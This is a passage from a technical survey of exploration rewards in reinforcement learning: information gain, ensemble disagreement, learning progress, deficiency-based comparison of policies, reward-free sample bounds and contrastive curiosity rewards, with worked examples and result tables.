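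The information also has to be about how the environment works, but some methods reward information about its current state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that every throw of a fair die then gives ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats, because each throw reveals which face came up. An agent with this reward could throw the die forever.

### Estimating information gain with neural networks

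In the coin and button examples, the agent can update its beliefs exactly. But a neural network that predicts the next state may have millions of weights, and nobody can compute the exact distribution over them.

VIME, which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, was the first method to use information gain in this setting. It keeps an approximate distribution over the weights of a network that models the environment, updates it after each transition, and uses the divergence of the new distribution from the old as the reward. Caron and colleagues argue that these updates take a lot of computation, and that planning is difficult because the agent learns how informative an action was only after taking it.

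The rearranged formula solves both problems because it needs only predictions. The usual approach trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, each starting from different random weights, and treats each network as one candidate model. The information gain is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose five networks predict which of two doors will open. If all five give each door a probability of one half, both entropies are 0.693 nats and the gain is zero. If three give the left door a probability of one and two give the right door a probability of one, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.673 nats, the individual predictions have zero entropy, and the gain is 0.673 nats.

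Information gain in this form is the disagreement among the networks. Five candidate models can give at most ln 5 nats, or 2.3 bits, because the agent can learn no more than which of the five is right. That is less than the 3 bits that a button with eight possible lamps provides.

Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain reward falls to zero as the agent gathers data, so that in the end the agent's values match those of its original task. The result has four conditions:

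- The prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one.
- With enough data, a statistical test can tell the true model from any model a fixed distance away.
- The next state is a function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, whose variance is the same everywhere.
- The number of observed transitions grows without limit.

The first condition excludes an agent whose initial belief rules out the truth. An ensemble of networks is not an exact Bayesian belief, so the proof does not cover the algorithm used in most of the experiments.

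The reward may also fall very slowly. For a Gaussian process, a model that gives exact beliefs about smooth functions, they derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + D/α)), where n is the number of transitions, D the number of inputs and α the smoothness of the true function. With two inputs and α = 2, a tenfold fall in the reward takes a thousand times as much data. The simulated ant in their maze experiments has 35 inputs (27 state features and 8 joint torques), so with the same smoothness a tenfold fall would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much data. This is a worst case for randomly collected data, and an agent that chooses its data well can sometimes do better.

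In practice the reward fell much faster. Caron and colleagues added noise to MountainCar and recorded several candidate rewards while an agent acted at random. In one version the noise was uniform, and in the other it was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. Ensemble information gain fell towards zero at a similar rate in both. Prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero, and the entropy was higher with uneven noise, although uneven noise gave the agent no more to learn.

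### When the noise is the same everywhere

Entropy and information gain also agree in stochastic environments if every action is equally noisy. The second term of the formula is then the same for all actions, so information gain equals predictive entropy minus a constant, and the two rank actions identically.

*MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) builds on this fact by adding information gain as a second bonus, alongside action entropy, to algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic. Its model predicts the next state and the reward, with Gaussian noise of constant variance σ². The paper shows that the two bonuses sum to the joint entropy of the action, next state and reward, minus the entropy of the noise. Since the noise entropy is constant, maximising the two bonuses is the same as maximising the entropy of the agent's actions and their consequences together.

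To calculate the bonus, they use an upper bound on the information gain:

Σ_j log(1 + σ_j² / σ²)

where σ_j² is the ensemble's disagreement about the j-th predicted number. If the agent's beliefs are Gaussian and independent across these numbers, the exact gain is half this sum, a difference that the weight of the bonus can absorb. The algorithm adjusts this weight automatically so that the policy seeks at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself.

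Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks with five seeds each. Some tasks penalised large actions, which often leads an agent that explores only through action entropy to do nothing. The information-gain agent did best on these tasks, and learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. On a simulated humanoid, versions of the method that learn from camera images reached the highest returns that they knew of for model-free algorithms. The method also needs an ensemble, which the agent uses only to compute its bonus. All these tasks had a reward, so the experiments show that information gain helps an agent that already has a task, but they do not test it as the only reward during pre-training.

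The equivalence between information gain and entropy holds only if the agent knows the noise level, and it can fail when the agent has to estimate that level. Caron and colleagues compared the two bonuses in noisy MountainCar, with 20 runs of at most 1,000 steps each. The agents planned by simulating 100 steps ahead with the ensemble. With uniform noise, where the two bonuses should rank actions identically, the agent reached the goal in 17 runs with information gain and in 10 with predictive entropy. With uneven noise, the figures were 18 and 8. Caron and colleagues suggest that errors in the networks' estimates inflate or shrink the predictive entropy even when the true noise is uniform.

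Planning mattered at least as much as the choice of bonus. Agents that only added the bonus to the rewards of past transitions never reached the goal under uniform noise, whichever bonus they used. In the maze tasks, planning without an information bonus also gave little improvement.

### Crediting a whole trajectory

The bonuses so far score each step separately. An agent that plans a run of fifteen steps could therefore count the same discovery fifteen times, for instance by standing at one unfamiliar junction. Information does not add up this way, because after the first visit the junction has less left to teach. (Whether even a perfect maximiser collects the most informative experience is a separate question, which Viteri and colleagues examine with an example about an alarm.)

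Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, derive a reward, conditional information gain, that credits each step only with what the earlier steps of the same run leave to be learned. They start from the information that a whole run provides about the model, which by the chain rule is the sum of the information from each step given all the earlier ones. They approximate the agent's beliefs with five networks and assume Gaussian noise of a single fixed strength. The reward for step t is

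r_t = log(disagreement at t + noise − the part of the disagreement that earlier steps explain)

Suppose the noise term is 1 and the agent plans two steps, each with a disagreement of 10. The reward for the first step is log 11, or 2.40. If the networks disagree about the second step in an unrelated way, its reward is also 2.40. If they disagree in exactly the same way, the first step accounts for 9.09 of the disagreement at the second, whose reward is then only log 1.91, or 0.65. Plan2Explore, the 2020 method on which Joseph and colleagues build, uses the disagreement as the reward and gives both steps 10 in either case.

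Using five networks creates a further difficulty, because each prediction consists of hundreds of numbers and one observation can be enough to determine which network is right. There is then nothing left to reward later in the run. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by summarising the relationship between any two steps in a single number. This discards directional detail, and the result is no longer a strict bound on the information gain. When they removed the summary in a maze for a simulated ant, exploration stopped early in training.

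The experiments compared seven methods on twelve tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 420 runs. All methods used the same world model, a network in which the agent practises imagined runs, and none received a task reward. Five tasks added a noisy TV that the agent could operate. In some grid worlds, for example, the otherwise useless "drop" action gave the floor new random colours, so the agent could choose when the colours changed but not what they changed to.

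On the three noisy grid worlds, only the two methods based on ensemble disagreement, conditional information gain and Plan2Explore, succeeded more than a few times. The others included random network distillation, prediction error and APT, which rewards states far from others in a batch as an estimate of state entropy. Conditional information gain beat Plan2Explore on all three grid worlds. In a noise-free sequence of seven rooms, it succeeded about ten times as often.

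APT, the entropy-based method, sometimes outperformed conditional information gain when there was no noise. In a maze with hidden keys and blocked doors, it succeeded about twice as often, because the task required the agent to reach many scattered objects. This advantage disappeared once the floor could change colour. On a puzzle with nine buttons, APT matched the coverage of conditional information gain but pressed buttons about ten times as often. The information-gain agent tended to choose presses that led to new configurations.

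Joseph and colleagues also measured the entropy of the agents' visits within each episode of the grid worlds. APT and E3B, which rewards novelty within an episode, usually had the highest entropy, but E3B was among the least successful. High entropy did not predict success, at least in tasks where the agent must find keys and open doors in the right order.

Conditional information gain was not the best method on every task. On an easy tabletop task, Plan2Explore and random network distillation covered everything sooner. On the noisy version of the button puzzle, a product of E3B and Plan2Explore did best, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why. Over all twelve tasks, they estimate a probability of more than 0.79 that their method beats any given competitor on a randomly chosen task. Their imagined runs are only 15 steps long, and the computation required grows with the cube of the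 length.

### Rewarding improvement instead of disagreement

An agent can also avoid ensembles altogether. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress, meaning the improvement in the agent's predictions. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

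r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

If an update halves the error, the agent receives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. On a random screen, an update does not reduce the error, so the reward is close to zero from the start.

Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, only then. They also prove that it is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and on this basis call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain. The inequality is weaker than that phrase suggests, because it allows one transition to earn a larger reward than another while providing less information. The proof also assumes that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its average error.

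The first test of Learning Progress Monitoring used images of handwritten digits. One digit always led to itself, and another led to a random different digit. The method's reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and favoured the random transition until then. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most when one wall displayed noise (1,434) and when an idle action produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, EDT, which rewards distance from the states already seen in the episode, was slightly ahead.

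Hou and colleagues made the comparison with ensembles on MountainCar. They divided the states into 100 cells and ran each method five times. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
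| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but learning progress also started from a lower level. Without noise, the ensemble explored considerably more. With noise, learning progress led the ensemble by six percentage points, but its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. A plausible reason for the ensemble's lead without noise is that learning progress rewards only what the network has just learned, so a hard but learnable transition gets no reward until the network starts to improve on it.

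Hou and colleagues also tested their agent on games with task rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where most methods of this kind score nothing, it began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

### Where ensembles confuse noise with ignorance

According to Joseph and colleagues, methods based on ensemble disagreement are immune to distractors "by construction", because the networks all learn the same average of a random outcome. But Plan2Explore did worse in the noisy version of their ant maze, where the walls changed colour, than in the clean version, and the ensemble in the MountainCar test lost a third of its coverage.

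One cause is that disagreement alone doesn't measure the noise. Suppose an outcome has a noise variance of 100, and after a hundred tries the networks' estimates of its average still have a variance of 1. A second outcome has a noise variance of only 0.01, but the networks have seen little of it and their estimates have a variance of 0.5. A reward equal to the disagreement favours the first outcome. The formula of Sukhija and colleagues, with the correct noise for each outcome, gives 0.01 for the first and 3.93 for the second. But Sukhija and colleagues assume one noise level for all states and actions, as do Joseph and colleagues. With a single σ² for both outcomes, the formula ranks them as the raw disagreement does, so the noisy outcome again gets the larger reward. Caron and colleagues avoid this by having each network predict the noise too, though the networks then have to learn it accurately.

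The networks may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the environment. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when networks can fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement outside that dataset is left over from their random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting α. If the agent's prior has spread τ, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², so it is four times too high when α is twice τ. Joseph and colleagues' five networks differ only in their starting weights, but the proof does not cover their growing dataset.

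The opposite error occurs when the networks agree too soon. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes an ensemble that predicts values instead of next states. Its members learned from shared targets and became so similar that their disagreement fell to about 10⁻⁷, far below the real information gain. The method therefore uses an estimated visit count N̂ instead, because the information gain about the agent's model is known to be at most 1/N̂. This rewards the rarity of a state, as entropy methods do, and has the same weakness, since every new image on a noisy screen has a low count.

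An ensemble can also treat something learnable as irreducible noise. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) explains that this happens when a model cannot identify some quantity from its inputs, even if a better-informed model could learn it. Suppose a door opens on every third push. A network that sees only the present state can do no better than predict a one-third chance of opening, and with enough data all five networks will agree on that prediction. The information gain is then zero, so the agent leaves the door, although it could have learned the door's behaviour completely by counting its pushes.

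## Does a perfect maximiser collect the most informative experience?

An agent that misjudges its own uncertainty may explore badly even if its reward is well chosen. To exclude such errors, Viteri and colleagues study exactly optimal policies and ask whether some other policy would have collected better evidence. In their small examples, another policy often collects better evidence when the reward is based on entropy, counts, surprise or empowerment, and sometimes even when it is based on changes in belief.

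### Comparing policies by what their histories can imitate

Viteri and colleagues start with a set of possible worlds, each a complete rule for how the environment responds to actions. The agent does not know which world is real. Following a policy for some number of steps produces a history of actions and observations. One policy explores at least as well as another if its history can be processed to imitate the other policy's history in every possible world. The processing can be random, but it must be the same in every world.

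Suppose a lever always opens the same door, but the agent does not know whether it is the left or the right one. Agent X pulls the lever and records which door opens. Agent Y flips a coin and records the result. Anyone with X's record can imitate Y by flipping a coin, but nobody with only Y's record can reliably imitate X, because any way of guessing the door is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. X therefore explores strictly better than Y.

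The size of the unavoidable error is called the deficiency:

δ(E, T) = min over decoders G of max over worlds Q of TV(G(E) in Q, T in Q)

Here E is the history the agent has, T is the history to be imitated, and a decoder is a rule for turning E into T. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome. The deficiency of Y's history relative to X's is 1/2. An agent that pulls the lever with probability s and otherwise flips the coin has a deficiency of (1 − s)/2.

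*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) uses the same measure, deficiency, to compare sources of information, and describes it as how well a decision maker who sees one source can imitate one who sees the other. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, using the imitated history instead of the real one lowers the expected payoff of a later decision by at most the deficiency.

A fixed tolerance would make the comparison inconsistent, because errors add up along a chain of imitations. Viteri and colleagues therefore require the error to shrink to zero as the agent collects more experience. They also compare policies from the first step, so an agent that closes off an opportunity at the start is marked down for it however well it explores afterwards.

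### More entropy, less evidence

The example for state entropy has three states and two possible worlds. From the start state, the action TEST leads to state x₀ in world 0 and to x₁ in world 1. The action RANDOM leads to x₀ or x₁ with equal probability in both worlds. The agent then stays where it landed. It learns which world it is in if it takes TEST, but learns nothing from RANDOM.

If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its discounted occupancy in world 0 is 1 − γ for the start state, γ(1 + p)/2 for x₀ and γ(1 − p)/2 for x₁. World 1 is the mirror image. The state entropy in either world is

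J = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2)

where h(u) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability u. TEST alone earns h(γ), while RANDOM alone earns h(γ) + γ log 2. The table gives the values for γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Time in start, x₀ and x₁ (world 0) | State entropy (nats) | Information about the world (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always TEST | 10%, 90%, 0% | 0.33 | 1 |
| TEST half the time | 10%, 67.5%, 22.5% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
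| Always RANDOM | 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.95 | 0 |

The entropy objective ranks the policies in the reverse order of how informative they are. An agent that maximises it always chooses RANDOM, and the deficiency relative to TEST stays at 1/2 however long the agent continues.

The extra entropy exists only across runs. In any single run, whichever action the agent takes, it spends 10% of its discounted time in the start state and 90% in one other state, so the entropy is 0.33 nats. Maximising the entropy of single runs instead would therefore remove the preference for RANDOM, but it would not create one for TEST.

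Deterministic dynamics would not fully solve the problem. Suppose RANDOM is replaced with two actions that lead to two known states, and TEST leads to one of two further states, depending on the world. The most even distribution gives each of the three reachable destinations the same share, so the agent chooses TEST in only a third of its runs. An agent that can restart would soon find out which world it is in, but an agent with a single run usually would not.

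Two related objectives fail in similar examples. The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions and unpredictable next states, and under every optimal policy in its example the agent reads the unknown bit with probability 1/3. Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) trains an agent to learn skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach. Under any optimal set of skills, the agent reads the bit with probability at most 1/2, because two skills that both read it would end in the same state and be indistinguishable.

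### The alarm and the entertaining display

Viteri and colleagues built an environment in which several other rewards all fail. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the agent never gets this report, but the display keeps working, and each button press shows a random colour and a digit that depends on the button. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and knows from the start exactly how the display works.

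Inspection is the better way to explore. A decoder can turn an inspecting agent's history into any playing agent's history by copying the alarm observations and generating the display's responses from the known rule. It cannot do the reverse, because after any finite silence a playing agent cannot tell whether the alarm will ring later or never. The playing agent's deficiency relative to inspection is therefore 1/2, however long it waits.

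Several rewards nevertheless favour play. A count-based bonus gives a reward of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has already seen N times. An agent that inspects sees only zeros, with at most two exceptions, so its total bonus over 1,000 steps is at most about 65. An agent that always presses the second play button gets at least 85, because its observations are spread over more values. At any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.

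A reward for surprise gives the same result at every discount. Both startup responses are worth 2 bits of surprise, although only the inspection report contains any information. Every later response of the active display is worth 1 bit because its colour is a coin flip, and a blank display is worth nothing. The alarm observations also surprise the playing agent at least as much on average as the inspecting agent, since the playing agent knows less about when to expect a ring.

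Empowerment fails because an active display gives the agent something to control. A playing agent can determine the digit at every display step, which gives one bit of empowerment, or half a bit per step averaged over display and alarm steps. An inspecting agent gets none, because it loses this control after inspection. Empowerment measures control, so maximising it can succeed while exploration fails. A decoder can imitate what the display would have shown, but the inspecting agent still has no control because its display stays off.

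### When information gain cannot tell the difference

An agent that maximises discounted information gain always inspects. Without a discount, every policy gains the same total information on the alarm machine. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. This belief has an entropy of 2 bits. The inspecting agent gets one bit at once and the other by waiting for the alarm, while the playing agent gets both by waiting. After ten silent opportunities, the playing agent assigns a probability of only 1/1,025 to an alarm still to come, and its uncertainty continues to fall towards zero. Both agents therefore gain 2 bits in total.

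The tie comes from the difference between average and worst-case error. Averaged over the agent's own prior, the playing agent's error vanishes. But at any finite time, there is a world in which the alarm will still sound, though the agent is almost certain it won't. A Bayesian who trusts the prior could reasonably say that playing loses only time, but the criterion of Viteri and colleagues requires reliability in every possible world, including those the agent considers very unlikely.

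Viteri and colleagues prove that if the set of worlds is finite and the prior gives each world nonzero probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another also has higher undiscounted information gain. No available policy can therefore explore strictly better than one that maximises information gain. If some policy explores completely, meaning that its history can be used to imitate the history of every other policy, then the maximisers are exactly the policies that explore completely.

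The proof relies on the least likely world having some positive probability *a*. If the average error is ε, the error in any single world is at most ε/*a*. For a prior that gives every world at least 1/1,000, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.1 in each. With infinitely many worlds, the probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no positive minimum, and the average error can approach zero while some world still has a large error. The result extends to certain infinite sets of worlds that are compact, which roughly means that any sequence of worlds in the set has a subsequence that converges to a world in the set.

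The theorem also requires an undiscounted objective, even though discounting breaks the tie on the alarm machine. Suppose an agent can either learn one of two bits immediately and lose access to the other, or wait ten steps and learn both. With γ = 0.9, the delayed information is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.70 bits, compared with 1 bit now. A discounted agent therefore takes the single bit, although it would learn strictly more by waiting.

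A most informative policy may not exist. In another of their examples, the agent can read only one of two unknown bits, and the history from reading one cannot be used to simulate the history from reading the other. Every policy in this environment is undominated, because learning more about one bit always means learning less about the other. Even a perfect maximiser therefore has to give up evidence about one of them.

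### Four bits at once or three in turn

Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other ways to reward a change in belief. The Brier reward sums the squared changes in the probabilities of the worlds, the absolute reward sums the sizes of the changes, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. All four lead the agent to inspect the alarm machine under every discount. They lead to different choices in an environment with sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. The action FULL reveals all four bits immediately. The action PARTIAL reveals the first three, one per step, and makes the fourth permanently unavailable.

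| Reward | Total for FULL | Total for PARTIAL, undiscounted | Agent chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 | FULL |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 | FULL |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 | PARTIAL |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 | PARTIAL |

The absolute reward measures how far the agent's beliefs move at each step. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, which moves the beliefs by 1 each time. Learning everything at once moves them by at most 2, so the agent gets more reward from several small steps than from one large one. The total expected information gain depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the beginning and end, so splitting the evidence into stages doesn't increase it. Both the Hellinger and absolute rewards still favour PARTIAL when γ is 0.9 or higher.

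These rewards come from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which proved that an agent maximising information gain learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds that in deterministic computable environments an agent that seeks surprise is also optimal in the long run. This is consistent with the four-bit example, because predictions of untaken actions concern only what the agent could still do from where it is, and after PARTIAL nothing it can do reveals the fourth bit. Viteri and colleagues compare from the start, when FULL was still available.

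They also examine compression progress, which rewards an agent when an update lets it describe its stored history more briefly. In their example, one of two buttons reveals which world is real and the other returns a coin flip. All later observations repeat the first. Averaged over the worlds, both buttons produce equally random histories, so a compressor that does not know which button is informative cannot favour it for being informative. Therefore, for at least one of the two ways to assign the buttons, some reward-maximising policy presses only the uninformative button at the start and never learns which world is real. Whether this also happens when the compressor knows the assignment is an open question.

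### A score that always rewards better exploration

For arbitrary sets of worlds, Viteri and colleagues propose scoring the imitation errors directly:

J_w(π) = 1 − Σⱼ wⱼ ℓⱼ(π)

Each j is a short experiment the agent could have run from the start, and ℓⱼ(π) is the error that remains in imitating that experiment after unlimited further experience under π. The weights wⱼ are positive and sum to one. A countable list of experiments is enough to approximate all possible randomised policies, even though there are uncountably many. The score increases with every strict improvement in exploration and requires no prior. But where evidence conflicts, as with the two bits, the weights determine which bit matters more, and the theory gives no guidance on how to set them.

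No general algorithm can compute this score, even in an environment with only two simple possible worlds. Suppose one action reveals which world is real and the other waits. Consider a policy that waits while it simulates a computer program, and reveals the world if the program ever stops. This policy scores the same as revealing the world immediately if the program stops, and the same as waiting forever if it doesn't. An algorithm that could compute the score of every such policy to any desired accuracy could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument applies to any objective that never ranks a better exploring policy lower and scores revealing the world higher than waiting. It doesn't rule out optimising such a score in a restricted setting, and in this example the agent should clearly reveal the world at once.

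### Twenty-two small planning problems

Viteri and colleagues tested two computable versions of their score on 22 sets of four or eight worlds, seven built by hand and fifteen generated at random. For each set, they computed three-step policies from the known response rules, without any learning. The first version minimises the average error in imitating all 128 deterministic three-step plans, and the second minimises the largest of these errors. They compared both with information gain, the Brier reward, a count bonus and random actions.

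They then measured how badly each policy's three-step history imitated the hardest of the 32,768 possible four-step plans. The average-error policy beat the Brier policy in 18 of the 22 cases, tied in two and lost in two. The largest-error policy won 19, tied one and lost two. These results are unsurprising because both objectives, like the test, measure imitation error.

Viteri and colleagues got the opposite result from a more demanding comparison. For each case, they searched for a policy that minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy. This policy beat the average-error policy in 15 cases, tied in one and lost in six, although the median difference was only 0.003. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither history could exactly reproduce the other, so the two policies made different compromises and neither explored strictly better.

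Giving the agent more steps also changed the ranking. The next test was whether a newly computed policy could reproduce all six methods' original three-step histories with an error of at most 0.02 for each.

| Objective | Cases reproduced after 3 steps | After 4 steps | After 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | 1 of 22 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
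| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average imitation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Largest imitation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The new objectives led only at five steps, and with a stricter tolerance of 0.01 their lead over Brier shrank to 9 and 10 cases against Brier's 9. They did worse on an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds, which measured how well the collected evidence supported yes-or-no guesses about the world. There the imitation-based objective tied with Brier five times and lost five times, failing the test of broad benefit that Viteri and colleagues had specified in advance. They designed the 22-case analysis after looking at the cases, and do not claim that their objective is better in general. Information gain and Brier are far easier to compute, and both satisfy the theorem in all 22 cases because every case has finitely many worlds and a uniform prior.

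These examples prove that perfectly optimising an exploration objective does not guarantee good exploration. However, they concern policies that are already optimal for their objectives. An algorithm that searches for a maximum-entropy policy may well try TEST during training, and its training data would then contain the evidence that the final policy never collects. The examples also do not show how often real environments force an agent to choose between noise that its objective rewards and irreplaceable evidence.

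### Guarantees for any later reward

Theorists had already asked how much experience an agent needs for tasks it does not yet know. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent explore for a number of runs without reward. The agent must then use the data to find a policy within ε of the best for any reward function, even one chosen by an adversary, without further exploration. The environment has S states, A actions and runs of H steps.

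The algorithm picks one state and one time step, rewards the agent only for being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to find policies that do this well. It repeats this for every state and step. The agent then replays policies chosen at random from the collection, taking a random action at each target, and uses the data to estimate the transition probabilities. For every state that some policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, each action appears in the data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as it would under the policy that takes it there most often. The remaining states can be ignored because they hardly affect the value of any policy.

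In the three-state example, this agent would discover TEST, because it practises reaching x₀ and TEST is the surest way there in world 0. The guarantee depends on restarts because the agent explores different routes in different runs. On the alarm machine, an agent that could restart would inspect in one run and play in the next, but Viteri and colleagues allow only one startup. Their criterion applies to irreversible choices and any number of worlds, but does not limit how long learning may take, whereas Jin and colleagues give an explicit number of runs.

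That number, leaving out constants and logarithms, is H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε. Later work reduced it. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that when transitions may change from step to step, every algorithm needs at least about H³S²A/ε² runs, which is about as many as the best known method uses. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 4 billion runs, compared with 40 million for a single known reward. The extra factor of S comes from preparing for every possible reward.

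Jin and colleagues write that an exact maximiser of Hazan and colleagues' entropy objective covers the states about as well as their own method. They calculate that a number of samples growing with S⁵ is enough to find a good enough approximation. Ridel and Cohen describe S⁵ as a requirement, but Jin and colleagues do not show that it is necessary and say that a sharper analysis may be possible.

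The calculation also uses the average of log d(s) over all states, which measures closeness to a uniform distribution, instead of the entropy. The two can be highest for very different behaviour. Suppose each run has two steps and the agent starts in room A. On the second step, it can enter any of 100 rooms with certainty, or try a difficult door that leads to room C 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it in A. The average of log d(s) is highest when the agent tries the door in about 1% of its runs. The entropy is highest when C makes up about 5 × 10⁻²¹ of all visits, because each failed attempt adds to the time in A, which is already half the total. A perfect entropy maximiser would in practice never see C, so if a later task placed its only reward there, the agent would have no data showing that the door leads to it.

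## What does a perfectly learned contrastive reward tell an agent to do?

The exploration rewards discussed so far need a density, a belief over possible worlds or an ensemble of models, all of which are hard to learn from images or robot joints. Mohamed and colleagues instead use a contrastive critic, which only has to distinguish true futures from random ones. Their method, C-TeC (curiosity-driven exploration via temporal contrastive learning), rewards an agent for actions whose true futures get low scores from the critic. If the critic is perfect, the reward can be analysed by hand, and in the simplest case it has the opposite sign from the reward behind the minimum-density rule.

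### From recognising futures to a reward

To train the critic, the agent takes a state s and action a from its buffer, draws a random number of steps, and looks up the state it had reached that many steps later. This is the true future s_f. Longer gaps are less likely, by a factor of γ for each extra step. The true futures of the other pairs in the batch serve as random ones. In most of the robot experiments a batch holds 1,024 pairs, so the critic has to pick one right future out of 1,024. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

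loss = −log [exp C(s, a, s_f) / Σⱼ exp C(s, a, s_fʲ)]

where C is the critic's score and the sum covers the true future and all the random ones.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used such a critic to reach goals, by choosing the action with the highest score for the goal. C-TeC turns the sign round and pays the agent −C(s, a, s_f) for a sampled future. The perfect critic is

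C*(s, a, s_f) = log p_T(s_f | s, a) − log p_T(s_f)

where T stands for the buffer. Suppose the kitchen makes up 5% of all sampled futures. If it makes up 20% of the futures that follow a particular action, the score is ln 4, and the agent earns −1.39 when the kitchen comes up. If it makes up only 1% of them, the agent earns +1.61.

Even a perfectly trained critic can differ from this formula by an offset that depends only on s and a. Adding the same offset to all the scores for a pair leaves the loss unchanged, because it cancels in the fraction. Eysenbach and colleagues warned that an agent choosing actions by score could then choose wrongly, and added a penalty that pushes the offset towards zero. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which concerns reaching goals safely, instead calculates the offset as the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over random goals, and subtracts it. For reaching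 goals, the offset only has to be the same for all actions in a state. In C-TeC, it has to be the same for all states and actions, because the agent adds up its rewards over many states.

The offset cannot be zero in C-TeC as implemented. The critic is the negative of a distance between two learned vectors, so it is never positive, but the true log ratio must be positive for some futures unless the future is independent of the present. The robot version includes the penalty with a weight of 0.1, while the version for Craftax, a survival game, omits it.

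### Surprise plus familiarity

If the critic equals the log ratio exactly, the average reward for an action is

E[r(s, a)] = −D_KL(p_T(s_f | s, a) ‖ p_T(s_f))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average reward is never above zero, even though single futures can earn positive amounts. The agent earns most where the futures of its action look like the futures in the buffer as a whole. Mohamed and colleagues split the expression into two terms:

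E[r(s, a)] = H(S_f | s, a) + E[log p_T(s_f)]

The first term, surprise, is high when the action can lead to many different futures. The second, "familiarity", is high when those futures are common in the buffer.

Suppose 40% of the future states in the buffer are at a junction, 30% are in a west room and 30% are in an east room. The table gives the reward, in nats, for four actions.

| Futures after the action (junction, west, east) | Surprise | Familiarity | Ideal reward |
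| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.09 | −1.09 | 0 |
| 10%, 90%, 0% | 0.33 | −1.18 | −0.85 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

The best action keeps every room open. Among the actions with a certain outcome, the better one leads to the more common place.

The order of the arguments also matters. In the order C-TeC uses, the divergence is finite as long as an action's futures stay within states already in the buffer, which Mohamed and colleagues describe as mode-seeking. In the reverse order, it would be infinite for any action whose futures miss even one state in the buffer.

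Averaged over the agent's experience, the ideal reward is roughly the negative of the mutual information between the current state and action and the future state. Training the critic raises a lower bound on this mutual information, and training the policy lowers it, so Mohamed and colleagues describe C-TeC as a two-player game. Part of the mutual information is how much the action helps predict the future state once the current state is known, which is close to what empowerment maximises. An ideal C-TeC agent therefore has an incentive to seek situations in which its choice of action has little effect on where it ends up.

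### Where the process could come to rest

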